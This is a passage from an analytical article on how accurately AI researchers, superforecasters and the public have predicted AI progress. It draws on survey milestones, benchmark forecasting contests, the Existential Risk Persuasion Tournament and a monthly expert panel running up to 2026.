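| Dates shuffled among tasks | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.27 (average shuffle) |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Levermore's rounding hardly affected the researchers' score but made their rivals look worse, although he thought it unfairly penalised the researchers. Many of the median answers were exactly five or ten years, so a small shift could push a five-year date past the five-and-a-half-year cut-off and abruptly change the forecast. When straight lines replace the rounding, the researchers' dates still score best, but timelines a fifth longer or shorter score almost as well. The score therefore gives little reason to prefer the researchers to someone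 moderately more or less optimistic.

The comparison in the last row of the table is harder to dismiss. Someone who had given every task the same 31% chance, the actual rate of 10 in 32, would have matched the researchers' score. Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, but the researchers' own forecasts add up to about nine tasks, and giving every task the corresponding 28% chance produces a score of 0.22. The researchers did well mainly because they judged the overall pace correctly, which was a real achievement. Their opinions about which tasks would come first added almost nothing to the score.

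The researchers may still have known something about the order. Forecasts that vary at random score worse than forecasts that are all the same, and the researchers knew just enough to offset that penalty. But Levermore's single shuffle scored 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. Roughly one shuffle in ten or twenty would match the researchers' real score.

The verdicts are also somewhat subjective, as Levermore acknowledged, and changing one can change the score as much as moving every date by a fifth. For example, he decided that AI had not yet beaten professional game testers at all Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 program had outscored a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test set, but Atari consoles had hundreds of other games. If that milestone counts as met, the researchers' score rises from 0.21 to 0.24 under his rounding, because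 they had given it only a 10% chance.

### The milestones by December 2026

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Some of the tasks he marked as unmet have since become possible, and a few forecast dates that were then in the future have passed. The table compares eight milestones with the year in which the median researcher thought the chance of reaching each would be 50%.

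| Milestone | Year of 50% chance | What happened | Researchers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Met by February 2023 | Little or none |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not met by February 2023 | Too fast |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 2021 | Not met by February 2023 | Too fast |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Too fast |
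| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Probably met in 2023 | Little or none |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | Too slow |
| Create a top-forty song | 2026 | Close by late 2025 | Probably small |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Met in 2025 | Too slow by 26 years |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The best human score was 90. The surveyed researchers had given such a result a 10% chance by 2031. They were even more cautious about AI that could choose and prove theorems worthy of the top journals, which they gave a 50% chance by 2066. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026),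 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

The Python milestone required only simple algorithms, such as one that sorts a list. Models have since solved much harder problems. Todd reports that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The essay task is harder to judge. Levermore marked it as unmet, but two weeks after his article OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a high-school test that includes essays. The survey also required the essay to get past a plagiarism detector, so a strict judge could still dispute the date. Counting the task as met by Levermore's cut-off would have hurt the researchers' score, because he rounded their forecast to 10%, even though they expected even odds only a year and a half later.

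The nearest evidence for songs is "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, which topped Billboard's country downloads chart in November 2025. Topping that chart takes far fewer sales than reaching the main top forty. The question was whether an AI song would be good enough to reach the top forty, so the lack of a hit doesn't settle it.

The laundry forecast was clearly too optimistic. Robots from companies such as Figure and Physical Intelligence were folding clothes in demonstrations by 2025, three years after the date the researchers had forecast, but the milestone also requires them to work as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. In StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019. However, it received game data directly, while the milestone required a program that watches video of the screen and beats the best players half the time. A laboratory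 might have managed that within a year if it had tried, but it is difficult to say what was feasible once laboratories lose interest in a game.

The researchers answered a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when games were the field's best-known success and computers could barely write a coherent paragraph. They may have expected the areas with recent successes to stay ahead. Their record on these eight tasks suggests that working in the field helped them predict the average rate of progress more than it helped them predict breakthroughs in a new area, although eight hand-picked tasks can't establish that.

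Researchers also seem to have remained too cautious about software after chatbots became popular. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Coding agents were already building working websites in 2025. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, some 28 years later than it did.

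### Asking for a year or for a probability

The forecasts also depend on whether AI Impacts asks for a year or for a probability, as the top-forty song question showed. It asks half of the respondents for a year, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the fixed-probabilities framing, and the other half for a probability, which the *Survey* calls the fixed-years framing. A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both.

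In the 2023 survey, changing the form of one question moved the median forecast by 20 years. The question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had to name a year gave this a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, or by 2043. Respondents who had to name a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 years, or by 2063. These are the raw medians in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis of the survey.

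The form of the question also had a large effect on forecasts for a single job. Respondents asked for the probability that AI could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. When others were asked for the year in which that probability would reach 50%, only about 15% named a year after 2043.

AI Impacts saw the same effect when it put many of its questions to members of the public recruited through an online work platform, so technical knowledge did not prevent the effect among researchers. But when Levermore looked at ten of the narrow tasks, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for only five of them, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

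It isn't yet clear which form produces better forecasts. Levermore scored only the answers that gave years, because the shortest period in the other form was ten years, which ended in mid-2026. The form that tends to produce earlier dates will probably look better for tasks that AI mastered early, such as writing Python code, but it may look worse for robotics.

### Every task or every occupation

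The largest framing effect in the surveys comes from asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast when someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the resulting dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. According to Adamczewski, news reports have mostly quoted the date for tasks.

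Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is not a forecast that employers will be slow to use AI. The gap is also hard to justify logically. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier.

The questions asked before the two forecasts may explain part of the gap. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered several jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give a later date. If so, people who answered about "every task" probably did not think carefully about the hardest tasks.

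The years 2047 and 2116 were calculated from all the responses and are not answers that a typical respondent gave. Each person supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. It could not average the years directly because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

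Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions and used the median of the curves instead of their mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski was unsure whether the median was an improvement, but was more confident that readers should see how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. Many were nearly certain that machines would be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, and many others were nearly certain that they would not.

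### How much the forecasts moved

The combined forecast for "every task" barely changed in six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey (Grace, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). Later publications put the 2022 figure at 2060. Zhang and colleagues also arrived at 2060 in 2019, although they defined human-level AI slightly more loosely, as machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now.

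The 2023 survey, conducted only fourteen months after the previous one, put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than before. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues, so the change in the invitation list does not seem to explain these shifts.

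The raw median answers also changed a great deal between 2016 and 2023, so the movement doesn't depend on how anyone fitted the curves.

| Question | 2016 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of AI doing every task | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of AI doing every task within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance of AI doing every occupation | 100 | 70 |

If the researchers had kept to the same calendar dates, the first figure would have dropped from 40 years to 33 as time passed, but it fell to 20. Both ways of asking about tasks show the shift, which makes it more convincing than if only one did. But the 13-year shift in the combined date is smaller than the 20-year gap between the two ways of asking in 2023, so even a large change of opinion is hard to detect unless the wording stays the same.

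Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could try, in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Changing a forecast in response to strong new evidence is sensible, but researchers who had expected a system like ChatGPT would have had little reason to move their dates earlier when it appeared. The size of the shift suggests that most researchers learned about this advance at roughly the same time as the public. Staff at OpenAI knew earlier, but they made up only a small part of the field.

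Zhang and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on whether individuals changed their minds. The combined forecast of the people they contacted again moved 14 years later, from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, even though language models improved quickly in that period. The group was too small to rule out chance, so the result may reflect only how loosely people hold views about events several decades away.

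### Seniority and region

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that, in a 2016 survey, neither researchers' seniority nor how often other papers had cited their work predicted when they expected AI to outperform humans at every task. If experience in machine learning gave people a clearer view of its future, senior and junior researchers might be expected to forecast differently. The result doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate, since the dates they forecast have not arrived, but it gives no reason to favour the forecasts of the most eminent researchers.

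Region made a much bigger difference. Respondents from Asia expected a 50% chance of such AI within 30 years, and those from North America within 74 years. Region here means where respondents took their first degree, and many of those from Asia were studying or working elsewhere.

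## Superforecasters and domain experts on the same questions, 2021 to 2025

The surveys show what researchers expected, but not whether outsiders would have forecast the same milestones better. Two projects allow a closer comparison. In 2021 a machine learning professor paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions.

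### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, leads the research group that created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 the group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of the money going to the later dates.

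Besides MATH, the contest covered three other benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, Something Something v2 tests whether a model recognises actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it recognises small pictures altered to mislead it. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for the first date with the results.

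| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were too low and too confident. Yet Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and they expected more than 50% by 2025. He was not sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in 2022, three years earlier than they expected.

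Steinhardt concluded that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and he recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he acknowledged that no researchers had registered forecasts in advance. Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, though for the first year the evidence about experts consists of Steinhardt's recollections.

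The size of the error on MATH was also partly due to chance. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The record until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

A delay would not have made the longer-range forecasts accurate, though. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score reached about the 75th percentile of their forecast four years early.

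Hypermind's software made the forecasts worse by limiting how much uncertainty people could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied to Steinhardt's article that without the limit, his range for MMLU would have had perhaps a 40% chance of including the result. He thought his MATH forecast would almost certainly have missed anyway. Another reader pointed out that scores on a new benchmark can rise sharply soon after its release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but a forecaster with no technical training could have looked up this kind of precedent in 2021.

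### The second year

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, a year before they came due. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared them with those of Hypermind and of Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from anyone who submits one.

The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4% from OpenAI's GPT-4, was at his 66th. Both were close to the middle of what he had expected. The Metaculus crowd made very similar forecasts and, by his reckoning, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

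Steinhardt had publicly criticised Hypermind's MMLU forecast when its median was 72.5%. He estimated that combining the methods of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would be enough to reach 74.2%. The forecasters had about another month to revise their answers. A practitioner's knowledge was useful because he could estimate a minimum for the next score from techniques that nobody had yet combined.

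His published reasoning for MATH also lets readers check whether he was right for the right reasons. He had listed several likely sources of improvement, which he could imagine adding 14 points in total, and by his count the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His list alone would have led to a forecast of about 64%, which was too low, but he also considered the overall trend in scores and ended up slightly too high.

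Steinhardt did well, but he was one practitioner answering two questions, and he was not typical. He had taught a class on forecasting and had just spent a year watching people underestimate the same two benchmarks. He suspected that researchers forecast better when they write down careful predictions than when they talk informally, and that those who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be good at it. Sarma and colleagues describe machine learning researchers as better calibrated by the second year, but they compare formal forecasts in one year with informal remarks in the other.

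Some practitioners also have information that outsiders cannot get. One person who forecast on Hypermind and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament declined to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Other readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether using such knowledge would have been acceptable. If someone with such knowledge does answer, a comparison of accuracy partly measures access to unreleased models.

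### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison from June to October 2022. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and disease. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about the long term.

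Accounts of the tournament differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, from the institute's series on the tournament, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, who worked with the institute to write up the forecasts about biological risks, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so the first article evidently swapped the two numbers.

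Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of domain experts. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of domain experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. Participants made their final forecasts in a fourth stage. Each team also wrote up the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower ones, and its main disagreements. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

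The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Questions about dates as distant as 2100 would resolve too late for such prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This may encourage effort, but it cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce good joint predictions. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. At the end, the domain experts' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

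### Who the domain experts were

The institute recruited domain experts by advertising and by contacting academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that study existential risk. People could also volunteer through the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where concern about such risks is common. The notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, included some initial questions for applicants about their views on existential risk.

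The published accounts do not establish how many of the 80 were practitioners. Williams classes 14 of them as experts on biological risk, and the group also included specialists in other threats, so fewer than 66 could have specialised in AI. An AI specialist might also study policy or long-term risk without ever training a model. When a reader asked about the backgrounds of the biological-risk experts, the organisers replied that they could not give participants' institutions and roles for reasons of confidentiality.

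The label "expert" could be broad. Of the 14 biological-risk experts, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some holding more than one role. Williams warns that they were unlikely to represent their field, partly because experts were recruited through groups concerned with existential risk. The same recruitment may have attracted AI specialists who expected unusually fast progress. If so, their forecasts would look good in a period of fast progress even if they understood the technology no better than their colleagues did.

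### The AI results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. QuALITY, the only one of the three benchmarks not in Steinhardt's contest, tests understanding of long passages of text. The last column shows how many times more likely the domain experts considered each outcome than the superforecasters did.

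| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The domain experts were closer than the superforecasters every time. How far off each group was depends on how the benchmark figures are read. They presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. On that reading, 50% is ideal because it puts the result in the middle of the forecast. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would be nearly perfect, and they would have moderately underestimated AI's scores on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters would have given AI at most a 10% chance of scoring as high as it did on MATH, and likewise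 on MMLU.

Both groups clearly misjudged the olympiad, a yes-or-no event. Even the domain experts put the odds at more than ten to one against it happening so soon. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had also publicly disagreed about it.

Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio of a little under three, which modestly supports the domain experts. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would show that the experts had considered the full set of outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters had, which would be strong evidence.

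Part of the experts' lead may have come from following AI news. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at only 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better because they knew of this result, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time. The superforecasters later raised their MATH forecasts a good deal, apparently because of news about this one model, though months of argument barely changed their views on long-term risk. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

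The superforecasters' predictions were still lower than the domain experts' after everyone had had time to read about Minerva. In August 2023, before the questions resolved, Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd's latest forecasts for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth. The crowd gave a 25% chance that MATH scores would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. A well-calibrated forecast would give 5% in each case, so both groups looked too low, the superforecasters more so. The final results confirmed that the superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts.

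### Green technology

The domain experts may have done well on the AI questions only because specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. The tournament's climate questions allow a rough check, since green technology advanced slowly.

| Measure in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
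| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the domain experts. They expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The domain experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters on both green technology measures and on AI, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. A general tendency towards optimism could have produced both results. But the climate specialists and AI specialists were different people, so the pattern doesn't show that the AI specialists lacked insight.

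### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Superforecasters and domain experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over the full set of questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between an average participant and one who did better than 57% of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

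This parity is weak evidence about AI forecasting, because superforecasters could cancel out a domain-expert lead on the four AI questions with an average lead less than an eighth as large on the other 34. The overall score is a reasonable guide to whom to trust about batteries, bioweapons and language models taken together, but someone interested only in language models should give more weight to the AI results, even though there are few of them.

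Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Only about 3% of participants would be expected to do that badly. Subject knowledge or forecasting skill therefore seems to have helped a great deal, though neither had a clear advantage over the other.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to about the 84th percentile. This gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Unlike individual forecasters, the medians may have beaten a forecast of "no change", though the evidence was weak. Even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation.

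The resolved questions are even less informative about the distant future. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the superforecasters' record gives no particular reason to accept or reject their low estimate of the danger from AI. A question due in 2030 will test the two groups on a larger claim, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

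### How trend extrapolation did on AI alone

The institute's summary does not report a separate score for trend extrapolation on the AI questions, but the MATH results show how a simple "no change" forecast would have done on one of them. Made in the autumn of 2022, it would have predicted that the best score would still be 50.3% in 2024. The AI experts' median forecast was 80%, and the actual score was higher still, so the experts were much closer than "no change", which was at least 30 points too low.

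A trend line would have been hard to draw from only two very different scores, because the forecast would have depended more on the choice of curve than on the data. The best score had risen by 43 points between August 2021 and June 2022. Another rise of that size would have taken it to about 94% by mid-2023, when the record was actually 69.6%, and continuing the trend would have taken it above the maximum of 100% by 2024. Someone extrapolating in 2021 would have predicted too little progress, because the early models all scored poorly and making them larger had brought only small gains.

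There was no earlier series of olympiad medals to extrapolate from, and a forecast of "no change" would have implied no gold medal. A forecaster could have extrapolated scores on easier problems, but would then have had to judge which score corresponded to gold. It is therefore impossible to say whether trend extrapolation beat domain experts on AI in this tournament.

A benchmark's trend can also depend on the scoring rules. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether that should count. One objected that the people who provided the human scores worked without calculators, and that code lets a model solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A forecaster who expected better mathematical reasoning and one who expected better tools could both have predicted the higher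 score, but only the first would have been right under a rule that excluded code.

### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus combines predictions from practitioners and outsiders into one forecast. Its success in Steinhardt's second year therefore shows that a mixed crowd can forecast well, but not that people without technical knowledge can match those who have it.

The crowd also has a longer record on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards faster or slower progress. But the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research publications. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be due to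 chance.

These errors are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on tests while investment and research grow less than expected. Prieto doubts that the questions support that conclusion. One measure of computing power came from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do not train AI models. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend on the timing of conference deadlines.

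Forecasts of what companies would spend on AI erred the other way. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 2022 tournament's forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 had already proved wrong in 2023. A record cost can only rise, so the forecast must have been too low. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the growth of supercomputers in general while underestimating the computing power that matters most for AI.

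Prieto also found that the crowd did worse on these questions than on others. It averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's questions about quantities, on a logarithmic scale where higher scores are better and zero is the score for treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. A Metaculus employee replied that the comparison was somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site. Larger crowds did no better than smaller ones, though every question had at least 25 forecasters.

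An earlier series of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew on a selected group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists. Their average score on questions about quantities was 1.77, and they showed no bias. This is weak evidence that the specialists helped, because the questions differed from the later ones and only 11 questions about quantities had resolved.

Most of Prieto's 69 questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, when forecasters had seen fewer surprises. Later forecasters seem to have adjusted, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, were mostly close to the results. But the ranking of the groups had not changed. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated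 AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it less.

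## The monthly expert panel that began in 2025

Much of Todd's evidence for that ranking comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Panel members answer five or six questions about AI about once a month, and the institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years. The panel is the best available test of whether practitioners forecast AI better than outsiders, because both groups answer the same dated questions in the same weeks, under rules the institute sets in advance.

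### Who is on the panel

In the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

At most 152 of the experts, or 45%, are practitioners. To find computer scientists, Murphy and colleagues looked for the most-cited authors in AI and for people whose papers had earned top ratings at leading conferences. More than half of the computer scientists who joined are professors. Of the 76 members of the industry group, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and they make up only 6% of all the experts. Another 21 work for other leading or well-funded AI companies, or helped to build a prominent language model.

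Practitioners on this panel are competing with other experts who also follow AI closely as part of their jobs. Many of the economists study AI's effects, and the policy group includes staff of RAND, the Brookings Institution and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress.

Employees of the biggest laboratories made up 18% of the experts on the institute's original list but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, which barely changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for differences between the laboratory staff who joined and those who didn't, and people who know about unreleased models may have had good reason not to join.

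Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules.

### Practitioners compared with economists and policy experts

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts. The forecasts did not support popular accounts that economists doubt AI progress and company employees are optimistic about it.

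The team compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks two groups' forecasts together from lowest to highest and checks whether one group's forecasts tend to rank higher. The four groups form six pairs, and the team compared each pair on 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them (7.8%) showed a difference at the 5% significance level.

Chance alone would produce about 20 such results. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, because people gave answers for several dates and probability levels. One accidental difference can therefore appear many times, so the 12 extra results are weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

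The test could easily have missed a moderate difference, though. Suppose we repeatedly pick one person at random from each of two groups. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the first person gives the higher forecast, minus the share in which the second does. It is 0 if neither group tends to forecast higher and 1 if everyone in the first group forecasts higher than everyone in the second. If two groups of n and m people really hold the same views, chance makes delta vary around zero with a standard deviation of roughly:

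√((n + m + 1) / (3nm))

Sixty-three computer scientists and 57 industry professionals answered the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) survey. With samples of this size, the standard deviation of delta is 0.11, so the test detects a difference only when the measured delta is above about 0.21. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true delta would have to be about 0.30, meaning that one group gives the higher forecast in 65 out of 100 pairs.

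For comparison, the average delta between experts and the public was 0.16. If industry staff differed from economists by that much on a question, a single comparison would detect it only about one time in three. The panel's results therefore make it unlikely that practitioners have radically different expectations from other experts, but a modest difference is still possible. Testing each question separately and counting the significant results is also a poor way to find a small difference that points in the same direction on every question.

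The similarity limits how much more accurate practitioners can be as a group, because the median computer scientist and the median economist will earn nearly the same score if their forecasts are nearly the same. Individuals can still differ greatly. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist with no more than 9% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while another quarter expected at least 30%. Whether someone builds models does little to predict which side of such a disagreement they will be on.

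### Superforecasters and the public

Experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, the test showed no difference between the two groups in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%.

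These percentages exaggerate how much closer the superforecasters were to the experts than the public was. With only about 60 superforecasters, the test detects a difference only when delta is at least about 0.16, while the much larger public sample lowers that threshold to about 0.08. Delta is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on group size in this way. It averaged 0.10 between experts and superforecasters and 0.16 between experts and the public.

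The table gives each group's median forecast on seven questions from the panel's first year.

| Question | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Mid-2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new-drug sales in 2040 from drugs found with AI | Mid-2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the largest data centres in 2030, in gigawatts | Late 2025 | 92 | 86 | 83 |
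| Year when three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Year when AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark | Early 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

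In 2025 the superforecasters expected much less of driverless cars than the experts did, and less even than the public. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. The questions also differ in kind, since driverless taxis depend on regulators, local streets and the cost of vehicles, whereas the task-length question is only about capability. Superforecasters may simply expect AI to become capable quickly and people to adopt it slowly.

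The institute has asked one question twice, so the answers can show whether opinions changed. Participants rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that the same people gave in mid-2025 and in April or May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

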